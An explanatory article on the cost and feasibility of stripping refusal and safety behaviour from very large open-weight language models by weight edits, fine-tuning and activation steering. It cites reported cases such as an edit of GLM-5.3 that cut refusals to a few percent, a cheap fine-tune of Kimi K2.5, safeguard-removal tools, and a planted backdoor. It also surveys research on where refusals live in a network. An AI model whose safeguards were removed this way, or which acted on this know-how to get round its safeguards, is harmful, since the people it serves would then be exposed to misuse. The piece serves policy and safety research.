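# What it costs to change safety behaviour in very large language models by editing their weights

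## Safety behaviour, weights, and the ways to change them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by doing arithmetic on stored numbers called weights (or parameters). The largest models have trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and follow other safety rules. The results of that training are stored in the weights, so changing them can change the safety behaviour too. People disagree about how much computing, time and hardware such a change takes, and about whether it can be made in the largest models without doing other damage.

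### From text to weights and back

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The program looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, each vector has 7,168 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 61 of them in K2. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplying vectors by matrices, which are tables of weights. A matrix W turns a vector x into Wx. After the last layer, the program turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a reply of 500 tokens takes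 about 500 of them.

A refusal is a high probability on words like "I can't help with that", and the same matrices that produce it also produce French grammar and long division. The file contains no line forbidding help with fraud that somebody could find and delete. Anyone who has the file can easily overwrite a weight, but it is hard to know what else that weight does. Replacing a weight matrix W with W + Δ changes its output by Δx for every input x, including inputs that nobody considered when choosing Δ.

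In a dense model, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward step of most layers into many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Where S is an expert that all tokens share, E_i are the others and g_i(x) is the router's score for expert i, the step computes

$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

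K2 has 384 experts in each such layer and uses 8 of them per token, plus the shared one. It therefore uses only about 3 percent of its parameters for each token. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32.6 billion of these active parameters, out of 1.04 trillion in total. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines roughly how much arithmetic each token takes.

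The published dimensions also show that nearly all of K2's weights are in its experts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million weights, and 60 of the 61 layers have 384 experts each, for a total of a little over a trillion weights. The model skips most of these experts for any given token, so it uses far fewer than a trillion parameters to calculate a single word.

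Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, went further in the same direction. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts per token, and the company scheduled its weights for release by late July 2026, according to Kimi (2026). Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters and 93 layers.

### What safety behaviour is and where it comes from

Refusal is the best-known part of safety behaviour and the easiest to count. Researchers give a model a fixed set of test requests and report the refusal rate, the share it declines. Safety behaviour also includes honesty, such as not asserting things without grounds, and keeping to restrictions, such as staying within an operator's limits on an automated task. A change to a model's weights can make it less honest without changing its refusal rate, so the refusal rate alone is not a sufficient measure of safety behaviour.

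Almost none of a model's safety behaviour comes from pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. In this phase the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text (15.5 trillion tokens for K2), and the resulting model will continue a dangerous recipe about as readily as a harmless one. Developers add the safety behaviour afterwards, in post-training. K2's developers first trained it on example requests with good answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

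*Kimi K2* describes a different way of scoring each kind of behaviour above. For refusals, people wrote initial requests about violence, fraud and discrimination, and a model disguised them, for example as role-play. K2 answered, and a judge model marked each exchange as a pass or a failure. For honesty, the team trained another judge model to check answers sentence by sentence for factual claims that the supplied material did not support. For instructions, code checked what it could, such as length, and a language model assessed the rest. A further check looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

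All of this happened in the same round of reinforcement learning that improved K2's mathematics and programming, and on the same weights. The team did not build a separate safety component, so the behaviour may be spread thinly over the whole network or concentrated in a small part of it. If it is concentrated, changing it would take little work, and it might be easy to do without affecting much else.

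A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and since each token goes back in as input, the answer depends on those steps as well as on the request. K3 is a reasoning model, unlike K2, and at launch it ran by default with the most reasoning it offered. A refusal from K2 has to take shape within the first few words of the reply, whereas K3 can first write several paragraphs about what the user is asking for and whether to help. In principle, these written steps could either correct or amplify a small disturbance caused by editing the weights. Kimi reports a related fragility, warning that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

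### Four ways to change what a model does

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' questions and wants it to stop recommending doses and refer them to a pharmacist instead. The hospital's engineers have four broad options.

They could write the rule into the prompt, the text that the model receives before the patient's question. This leaves the model unchanged. Developers also rely on prompting for safety. For example, Kimi says that K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when a task is ambiguous, and advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to state them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. But the model receives these instructions as text, and other text can counteract them.

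Engineers could steer the model by altering its internal vectors during the forward pass. They might find that the vectors at some layer tend to lie in one direction when the model responds cautiously, and add a little of that direction to them on each pass. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the extra code stops running.

They could also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new examples, here perhaps some thousands of patient questions with the desired replies. After each batch, the program works out how every weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. For K2, the weights and the running record of those adjustments take up about 6 terabytes of GPU memory, of which the weights are about a third. Common shortcuts freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones.

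A weight edit changes a model without further training. The engineer decides which weights to change, calculates the change directly, usually from measurements of the model's internal vectors on sample text, and writes the new values into the file. Fine-tuning also produces a file with changed weights, so someone who received only the altered file might be unable to tell which method was used.

| | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Access it needs |
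|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that goes in | While the text stays in the conversation | Permission to send text |
| Steering | Internal vectors during the forward pass | While the extra code runs | Control of the running model |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, in many small steps | Until someone changes the weights again | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Weight edit | Chosen weights, by direct calculation | Until someone changes the weights again | The weights |

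Weight changes get most of the attention in arguments about safety because they last (see the duration column). A prompt or a steering vector applies only to the installation where it is used, so anyone who sets up another starts from the original model. Altered weights are saved in the model file, so every copy of that file has the same changed behaviour.

### Who can reach the weights

A company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model as an online service. Customers send and receive text, while the weights stay on the company's machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which users cannot modify, whereas anyone can modify a model whose developer has published the weights. Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, but the provider runs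 the training and can inspect the examples or refuse the job. Outsiders can therefore edit weights directly only in open-weight models, unless they steal a closed model's weights. The developer of a closed model can edit its own weights at any time.

Developers who publish a model's weights seldom publish its training data, so most models with published weights are not fully open-source. An outsider can change every weight in K3 without knowing what data produced them.

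Developers also have less control over open-weight models after release. If the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it can correct the weights for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected file, but the old copies still work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this a central objection to releasing the most capable models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that such models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights once they are out. Nvidia, which favours open models, replied that attempts to weaken safeguards "are not unique to open systems". That is true of misuse in general, since people also use prompts to talk closed models out of their rules, but it does not address the problem of recalling released weights.

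The provider of a closed service can run filters and monitoring around the model, and these keep working even if the model's own refusals fail. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA write that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards are then "no longer universally enforceable". Anyone who deploys an open-weight model and wants filters and monitoring has to add them.

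### Four meanings of "too complex to modify safely"

People who say that a trillion-parameter model is too complex to modify safely may be making any of four claims. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others, so the following sections test each claim separately.

On one reading, editing the weights of a very large model fails to change its safety behaviour because that behaviour is so widely distributed, or so well supported by written-out reasoning. If refusals measurably rose or fell after an edit, the claim would be false for that model. The general warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA is evidence against the claim, but it concerns open-weight models as a class and doesn't establish whether the claim is true of the largest ones.

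Changing the behaviour may be *possible but unaffordable* for nearly everyone. Kimi recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), which few private individuals own. But that recommendation is for serving the model efficiently, so it is a poor guide to the least hardware that could hold the model for a few hours, and people can rent accelerators by the hour. Affordability also depends on who is paying, since a sum that rules out a hobbyist may be small for a company or a government. Developers might also deliberately make the behaviour harder to change by building in tamper resistance, which means that a safeguard takes a lot of effort to undo even for someone who holds the weights.

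A third version is that the change is possible and takes few resources, but *it breaks something else*. These side effects might include a model losing some of its skill at mathematics along with its refusals, or a model edited to refuse more starting to refuse harmless questions. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA report that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that damage to capability will deter tampering. It is also a problem for well-meaning users, since compression is routine and a company that compresses a model to save memory may lose some of the protections without noticing.

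The last claim is that *nobody can verify the result*. Even if an edit did exactly what its maker intended, the maker can check only by testing the model, and no test set covers every request. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They propose a cryptographic signature to prove that a file matches the one its developer published. A signature exposes tampering by third parties, but not mistakes in the developer's own edits. Experiments with hidden triggers show how much a test can miss. Help Net Security describes one in which researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters to plant a lasting backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears.

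Also, not everyone who modifies a model needs to do so "safely". A developer who edits a model to make it more cautious has to meet all four conditions: the edit must change the behaviour, require an acceptable amount of resources, disturb little else, and come with some assurance that it worked as intended. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards needs to meet only the first two, and can accept a model that has become somewhat worse at other things and that nobody has checked. An outsider could therefore remove the safeguards from a model that is too complex for its own developer to modify with confidence.

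## The case that modification is cheap even at the largest sizes

People who think modification is cheap accept that a trillion-parameter model is complicated, but they argue that nobody has to understand the complications to change how it responds to harmful requests. AI companies have spent millions of dollars on safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 article that first ran in the Financial Times. If someone with the weights can undo that work for a few thousand dollars and still have a capable model, size does very little to protect the safety behaviour. The argument rests on a handful of cases in which someone made the change and reported what it took.

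### Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced in August 2026. A month later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks. On 29 September Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The team reports that attackers could get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The rate reached 100 percent with a version whose weights the team had edited to weaken its refusals.

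The edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400, or about $2 per GPU-hour, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Eight rented GPUs could do the work in eleven and a half days. Before the edit, the model refused more than 90 percent of the requests in standard sets of harmful prompts, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Afterwards, it refused about 3 percent and 2 percent of requests in two of these sets and 12 percent in a third, according to ITmedia.

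A model that answers everything badly would be of little use to an attacker, so the team also tested the skills an attacker would want. The edited and original versions did equally well on science tests, but the edited version scored a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests. Neither kind of test measures honesty.

If the edited GLM-5.3 reasoned as usual in the refusal tests, its low refusal rates mean that its written reasoning usually did not bring refusals back. Anthropic published a screenshot of one exchange in which, as Kumari describes it, the model recognised the risks and then followed the harmful instruction anyway, though one exchange can't establish how often this happens.

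The team had no earlier experience with this kind of edit, according to *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, so some of the 2,200 GPU-hours may have been spent learning how to do it. Vonk's blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) puts the price at about $1,200, which would pay for 600 GPU-hours at the same rate. This lower figure is probably best read as an estimate of what a practised team would need, and it is weaker evidence than an actual bill.

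Press accounts disagree about which model the 2,200 GPU-hours were spent on. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says it was GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, in which case editing the full model could have cost considerably more. ITmedia and DonanımHaber both say it was GLM-5.3 itself, so the reporting slightly favours the full model. Tom's Hardware also differs on refusal rates after the edit, giving 6 percent for GLM-5.3 and 14 percent for Flash. The 6 percent may not be a real conflict, since the average of 3, 2 and 12 is just under 6.

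Sources also disagree about the model's size. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as its predecessor, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the released model as having 320 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware's estimate that the weights fill 306 gigabytes at one byte each fits the smaller number. Both figures are below a trillion, and Kimi K3 is between four and nine times the size of GLM-5.3. The test is good evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but extending it to the very largest models requires assuming that nothing important changes in between.

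Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to closed models and is considering a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware speculates that companies like it are turning against open weights because they are losing customers to cheaper open models. A low cost for stripping a Chinese competitor's safeguards also helps Dario Amodei's case against releasing the most capable models. But anybody with the weights and a few thousand dollars can check the result, and Kumari reports that several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Those releases are strong evidence that outsiders can make such a change quickly, though they don't confirm the cost that Anthropic reports.

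A more serious doubt is whether GLM-5.3 had much safety behaviour to remove. The firm Irregular ran its own cyber tests on the unaltered model and found that it refused none of the offensive tasks, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Anthropic's team got the unedited model to comply with harmful cyber requests 64 percent of the time with a deceptive prompt, and 92 percent of the time by interfering with its written reasoning. On such requests, the $4,400 edit added only the last few percentage points of compliance. If Zhipu's safety training was unusually weak, the cost of undoing it may be a poor guide to the cost for a model with more thorough safety training.

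On the standard sets of harmful requests, the original GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware, and the edit removed nearly all of those refusals. So the model did have ordinary safety behaviour of the kind that developers usually measure. But refusal rates don't measure how firmly that behaviour is fixed. Two models might both refuse 95 percent of harmful requests, and one might still take ten times as much work to change.

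In Anthropic's comparison with Claude, Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. But outsiders can't edit Claude's weights, so they could not have used the most effective of those attacks on it. The comparison supports keeping weights private, but it doesn't show whether Claude's trained refusals would survive a similar edit better than GLM-5.3's did.

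### Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5

The cheapest reported change to a very large model used fine-tuning rather than a direct edit of the weights. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, from April 2026, describes changing the safety behaviour of Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2, which, like K2, has about a trillion parameters. The fine-tuning took about ten hours and under $500 of computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, $500 would buy 250 GPU-hours, or 25 GPUs for ten hours. Most people don't own that much hardware, but many could afford to rent it for a day.

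This is the most direct evidence against the idea that changing the safety behaviour of a trillion-parameter model is unaffordable. It has less bearing on whether a direct edit works at that size. Fine-tuning corrects the weights as it goes, so the person running it doesn't need to know where in the network refusals come from, but someone calculating a direct edit has to locate them in advance. If the measurements pick out the wrong part of the network, or only one of several parts that produce refusals, the edit fails and no later step repairs it.

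So fine-tuning could succeed on a trillion-parameter model even if a direct edit fails on the same one. The main evidence that something like this happens is a study of weight edits on the original Kimi K2. The distinction matters less for policy, because an attacker who wants a compliant model will use whichever method works, and a government worried about released weights has to plan for the cheapest one. It matters more to a developer who wants to make a small, precise correction without another round of training.

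### What removing safeguards does at different sizes

The two cases above each involve a single model. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the same tests on five versions of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*). They weakened each model's safeguards in several ways and measured how much dangerous help it could then provide.

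Asking a model for weapons advice and having experts grade the answers would be the obvious measurement, but no suitable test existed and publishing one would itself be risky. The team used two substitutes. One was the compliance rate *c*, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model went along with. The other was its accuracy *a* on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless technical knowledge, which models rarely refuse to answer. They multiplied the two to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", and called the difference between the altered and original versions the safety gap:

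$$\text{safety gap} = c_{\text{altered}}\,a_{\text{altered}} - c_{\text{original}}\,a_{\text{original}}$$

The multiplication reflects the idea that a model is dangerous only if it can produce the answer and does not refuse to give it. The score is zero if the model always refuses, however capable it is, or if it complies but lacks the knowledge to answer.

The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied noticeably more often. After the changes, compliance reached as much as 95 percent. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which on the biology questions stayed at about 55 percent for the smallest Llama and about 85 percent for the largest.

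Suppose, as a rough illustration, that safeguards hold compliance to 5 percent at every size and that removing them raises it to 95 percent. The estimate for the smallest Llama then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and for the largest from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look about equally harmless with safeguards on, but the larger one is much more dangerous once they are removed, because it already contained more knowledge. The team's actual results followed this pattern in both families. The estimate stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models and rose with size in the altered ones.

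Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens as models grow, up to 405 billion parameters. This lends some support to the case that modification is cheap, because if complexity made larger models harder to change, one might expect compliance after the change to fall with size, and the gap with it. But the gap measures what an attacker gains from the change rather than its cost, so it could widen even as the price rose, as long as somebody was prepared to pay. The team describes the computing involved as "relatively minimal" at every size but doesn't give a price.

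The largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, also needed special treatment because the team's software could only handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on its machine, which had eight H100s (high-end Nvidia GPUs). The team separately fine-tuned a compressed copy of the model, but couldn't edit that copy's weights directly. The series therefore covers direct edits only up to 72 billion parameters, and the point at 405 billion comes from fine-tuning. Memory and software limits prevented the direct edit, so the gap in the data isn't evidence that the edit would have failed. It is one small example of how engineering gets harder as models grow, even when the underlying calculation stays the same.

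Fine-tuning also damaged the models more than direct editing did. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model a hundred harmless trivia questions and had another language model grade the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while direct edits made little difference. The multiple-choice tests had detected none of this damage, so a team that relied only on them would have concluded that neither method harmed the model's abilities.

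Some of the fine-tuning used only harmless examples, because earlier research by Qi and colleagues had found that even these can weaken a model's refusals. When this happens by accident, the safety change adds nothing to the cost of fine-tuning done for another purpose.

All of these models were relatively easy to modify because, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, their developers had given them fairly standard safety training and had not tried to make it resistant to tampering. They are also dense models that answer without writing out long reasoning first, whereas the largest current open-weight models mostly use a mixture of experts and reason at length. The researchers would want results from more model families before treating the trend as general.

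### Minutes for smaller models

Removing safeguards from models at the lower end of the size range no longer takes a research team. A Financial Times journalist used freely available software to strip them from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had declined. The software's developer told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, said the job used to require someone more informed and persistent.

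These reports provide less evidence than the research cases. The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group that took part in the tests, gave examples of what the altered models would discuss, but they published no refusal rates from before and after the changes and no check of whether the models had become worse at anything else. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so the journalist may have worked on a compressed copy. The 90 minutes for Gemma 4 is the developer's own account of how soon he finished, so it can't be converted into an amount of computing.

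Neither company disputed that the technique works. Google called it a known technical challenge for all open models and said that it tests its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what a model can do before releasing it, and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds a way to reduce that risk. Basing the decision on a model's abilities makes sense if refusals are cheap to remove, since an attacker can then use those abilities.

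### Comparing the reported costs

| Model | Total parameters | Kind of change | Reported cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | Fine-tuning | Under $500; about ten hours | *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion or 320 billion (accounts differ) | Weight edit | About 2,200 GPU-hours; $4,400 | ITmedia |
| GLM-5.3 | As above | Weight edit | About $1,200 (estimate) | Vonk |
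| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Fine-tuning | No sum given | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, smaller versions | 0.5 to 72 billion | Fine-tuning and weight edits | No sum given; one machine with eight GPUs | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Weight edit | Under ten minutes | The Irish Times |
| Gemma 4 | Not given | Weight edit | Finished within 90 minutes of release | The Irish Times |

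The cost doesn't rise steadily with model size. The largest model in the table was cheaper to change than GLM-5.3, and the increase in cost from Llama 3.3 to GLM-5.3 is far too big for size to explain. If the journalist's ten minutes had used all eight GPUs of a large server, they would have used 1.3 GPU-hours. Anthropic's team used well over a thousand times as many on a model at most ten times as large. Most of that difference must come from something other than the number of parameters, perhaps inexperience, repeated attempts or a more thorough search for a good edit. Which explanation is right depends on what the GPU-hours were used for.

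If model size doesn't determine the cost, a still larger model needn't be much more expensive to modify, which gives some support to the case that modification is cheap. But the figures in the table are too sparse and inconsistent to establish a trend. Only three of the rows include a sum of money, and two of those concern the same edit. The rest mix GPU-hours, minutes on an unspecified computer and time elapsed since a release. The rows also differ in their methods and standards of success. A few alarming answers to a journalist, for example, are much easier to obtain than a refusal rate of 3 percent on a fixed test.

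There is also a selection effect, because people report the changes that worked. Someone who spent $10,000 on a large model and got gibberish would have less reason to publish, and the table lists no such failures. The sums leave out labour. Anthropic's researchers were paid, and a specialist's pay for a couple of weeks could easily exceed $4,400. A hobbyist may not count their own time as a cost, but still needs the skill.

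The change is affordable even after allowing for wages, failures and a larger model. Multiplying Anthropic's bill by ten to cover these gives $44,000, which is within reach of a small company or a moderately well-funded criminal group. Only one person has to pay for the modification, because those who download the altered model pay nothing for it and need none of the skill that went into it. The developer of the software that the Financial Times tested said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times.

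Tom's Hardware argues that the real barrier is running the model rather than modifying it. Running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take about eight H200 GPUs, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. Generating 100 million tokens at 100 tokens per second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. At the same rental prices, Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours would have cost about $8,300 rather than $4,400.

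The estimated running cost looks too high because it assumes that the machine produces a single stream of text at 100 tokens per second. Servers normally handle many streams at once, which spreads the cost across them. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours on a cyber exploit at a cost of $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, and Tom's Hardware estimates that this bought between 100 million and 300 million tokens. An attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 would pay more, since Flash is a smaller model and Zhipu runs it on shared machines, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 400 for a similar amount of text. Whatever the true figure is, everyone who runs the original model on their own machines pays it too, so it limits what people can do with GLM-5.3 in general but adds nothing to the cost of removing its safeguards.

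## The case that very large models resist modification

People who doubt that anyone can edit the largest models usually accept that small ones are easy to change. Their argument concerns how a big network stores behaviour, and it has four steps:

1. A very large model spreads its safety behaviour over many layers and sub-networks.
2. A small edit reaches only some of them.
3. The parts that the edit missed restore the behaviour.
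4. So nobody can edit the behaviour out.

Suppose ten parts of a network each add 1 to a total, and the model refuses a request whenever the total is 4 or more. An edit that disables three parts leaves a total of 7, so the model still refuses. Anyone measuring only the refusal rate would think the edit had done nothing. A real network might be even harder to change, because later layers work on the output of earlier layers and could strengthen a weakened signal.

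But refusals in the toy network stop once seven parts are silent. Such redundancy sets a minimum size for an effective edit, and the fourth step follows only if an edit of that size is infeasible. So even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion could be false. Whether it holds depends on how much of the network takes part in refusals and how strongly the rest compensates.

### How widely models spread refusals

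The main evidence for the first step comes from Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model willing to help with authorised hacking. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, its researchers Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried to weaken refusals about cybersecurity while leaving other refusals alone, in 24 open-weight models ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to 1 trillion (Kimi K2). Earlier research had found that editing only a few layers could be enough to remove refusals. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that this didn't hold for many newer models, where refusals depended on a much wider range of layers, especially in mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of experts per layer.

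In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They used steering to trace which attention and feed-forward steps build up the internal signal behind refusals. Between 28 and 48 percent of the steps they examined were enough to reproduce 88 to 101 percent of the full steering effect. They conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded" in these models.

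The two results conflict less than the wording suggests. A third of the steps is well short of the whole network, but it is still large enough that a small edit could easily miss most of it. Siu and colleagues also found a backup in two of their models, where steering only the steps they had excluded still worked to some degree. They leave open whether larger models have more of this redundancy. Size doesn't explain the backup within their small sample, since it was clearest in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which is nearly the same size, had almost none.

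Refusals can also be concentrated or spread out within a single layer, where a behaviour may correspond to one direction in the model's internal vectors or need several. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to steer the refusals that safety training produces, and that several different directions work about equally well. Even five directions together didn't reliably capture refusals in more general contexts. A model could therefore use many layers to produce its safety refusals and still represent them simply at each layer.

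According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), no single direction accounts for refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing one candidate direction turned only 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers. Removing another eliminated 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the model produce nonsense. This is good evidence that refusals can be distributed, but enormous size isn't the cause here, because GPT-OSS-20B has about a fiftieth of K2's parameters.

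### Expert routing as an obstacle

Mixture-of-experts models give the argument a more specific mechanism. In each layer, the router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix R, which has one row per expert, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Rx)$$

The router picks the experts with the highest probabilities, and each layer of K2 has about ten quadrillion possible combinations. The selection depends on the token and its context, so two differently worded requests for the same harmful thing may pass through different experts.

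A mixture-of-experts model could protect refusals through redundancy. If many experts have each learned to push towards a refusal, an editor who changes only the experts used on one batch of test requests will miss others used on the next. An edit could also change the routing, because changing an early layer alters the vectors that reach later routers. The model may then start using experts that the editor never measured.

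Researchers who edit facts have measured this second effect. They compare the set A of experts that a token used before the edits with the set B that it used afterwards, by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) reports how much a thousand factual edits changed the choice of experts in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which uses eight experts per token. Similarity is the number of experts used both before and after the edits, divided by the number used at either time, so a token that keeps four of its eight experts scores 4/12, or 33 percent. After ordinary fine-tuning, similarity fell to between 24 and 30 percent, which means that a typical token kept only three or four of its experts. Routing shifted about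 as much for facts that the edits were not meant to change.

Changing the weights can cause rerouting, but it doesn't have to. *MoEEdit* (2026) introduced a factual editing method designed to keep routing stable, which left similarity at 87 to 90 percent in the same comparison. Nobody has shown that the figures would be the same for refusals, which a model may store quite differently from facts.

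Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested refusals directly in three smaller mixture-of-experts models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They found that routing did not interfere with steering. Compliance with harmful requests rose to between 66 and 94 percent, depending on the model and its system prompt, although the weakest model had already complied with up to 64 percent before steering. A signal taken from one expert achieved 78 percent of the full effect on average, but only 54 percent when the expert had to come from the layer that worked best for ordinary steering. They conclude that some experts carry far more of the refusal signal than others.

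*RARE* (2026) suggests one reason why routing was less of an obstacle than it might seem. In its experiments, the experts a model used changed much less between refusing and complying with the same request than between requests on different subjects. If that is typical, routers mostly sort text by topic, and a model doesn't use a separate set of experts to refuse.

These results are weaker evidence about weight edits than about steering. Ordinary steering alters the vector after the experts' outputs are added together, so it works whichever experts the router picks. A weight edit has to change the matrices that produce the signal, so redundant experts could matter more for weight edits. The models were also small. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts in each layer, a twelfth as many as K2. Marbut and colleagues expect their results to carry over to full-size models but didn't have the computing power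 to check.

### Whether the rest of the model restores refusals

Almost no one has observed refusal behaviour recovering in a large model after an edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues explain their results by saying that redundant experts can partly compensate for an edit, but they didn't measure this compensation.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models away from the question they were answering, in experiments that did not involve harmful requests. Sometimes a model went off topic, stopped with a phrase like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still active. A reasoning model with a stronger tendency to correct itself might reason its way back to refusing harmful requests. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 openly corrected itself in only 3.8 percent of cases, far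 too few for a reliable defence. Smaller models did so less often, which fits the idea that self-correction grows with size.

Another possibility is that a larger model drowns out a disturbance because it does more computation afterwards. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) proposes this after finding that steering had less effect on larger versions of Llama 2. The researchers fitted a curve to the peak effect y, where x is the number of parameters, apparently in billions:

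$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The curve gives an effect of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline happens between the first two sizes, and after that the curve is flat, so extending it to a trillion parameters would predict no more resistance than at 70 billion. Extending it that far would be unwise, however, because the researchers had only three models, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points. They also found that steering away from refusals worked much better than steering towards them, so the method works less well for developers who want to make a model more cautious.

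The closest thing to a test of the third step at a trillion parameters is an informal experiment on Kimi K2.5, done in early 2026 by someone who had been studying AI safety for only about a month. Simple steering reduced the share of English answers with a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party from about half to 7 percent, but it was much less effective against refusals of harmful requests. Many of the remaining 7 percent were refusals to help with something illegal, such as sabotage, so ordinary safety behaviour affected the results of the political test too.

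The experimenter thinks the English-language bias was easy to isolate because someone had probably added it deliberately, whereas refusals have many sources. A model may decline a request for a weapon both because of explicit safety training and because other training has made it generally considerate. Steering was also less effective against political bias in Chinese. The experimenter suspects that this bias comes from the large body of Chinese text the model learned from, which would make it harder to separate from everything else the model knows about the subject.

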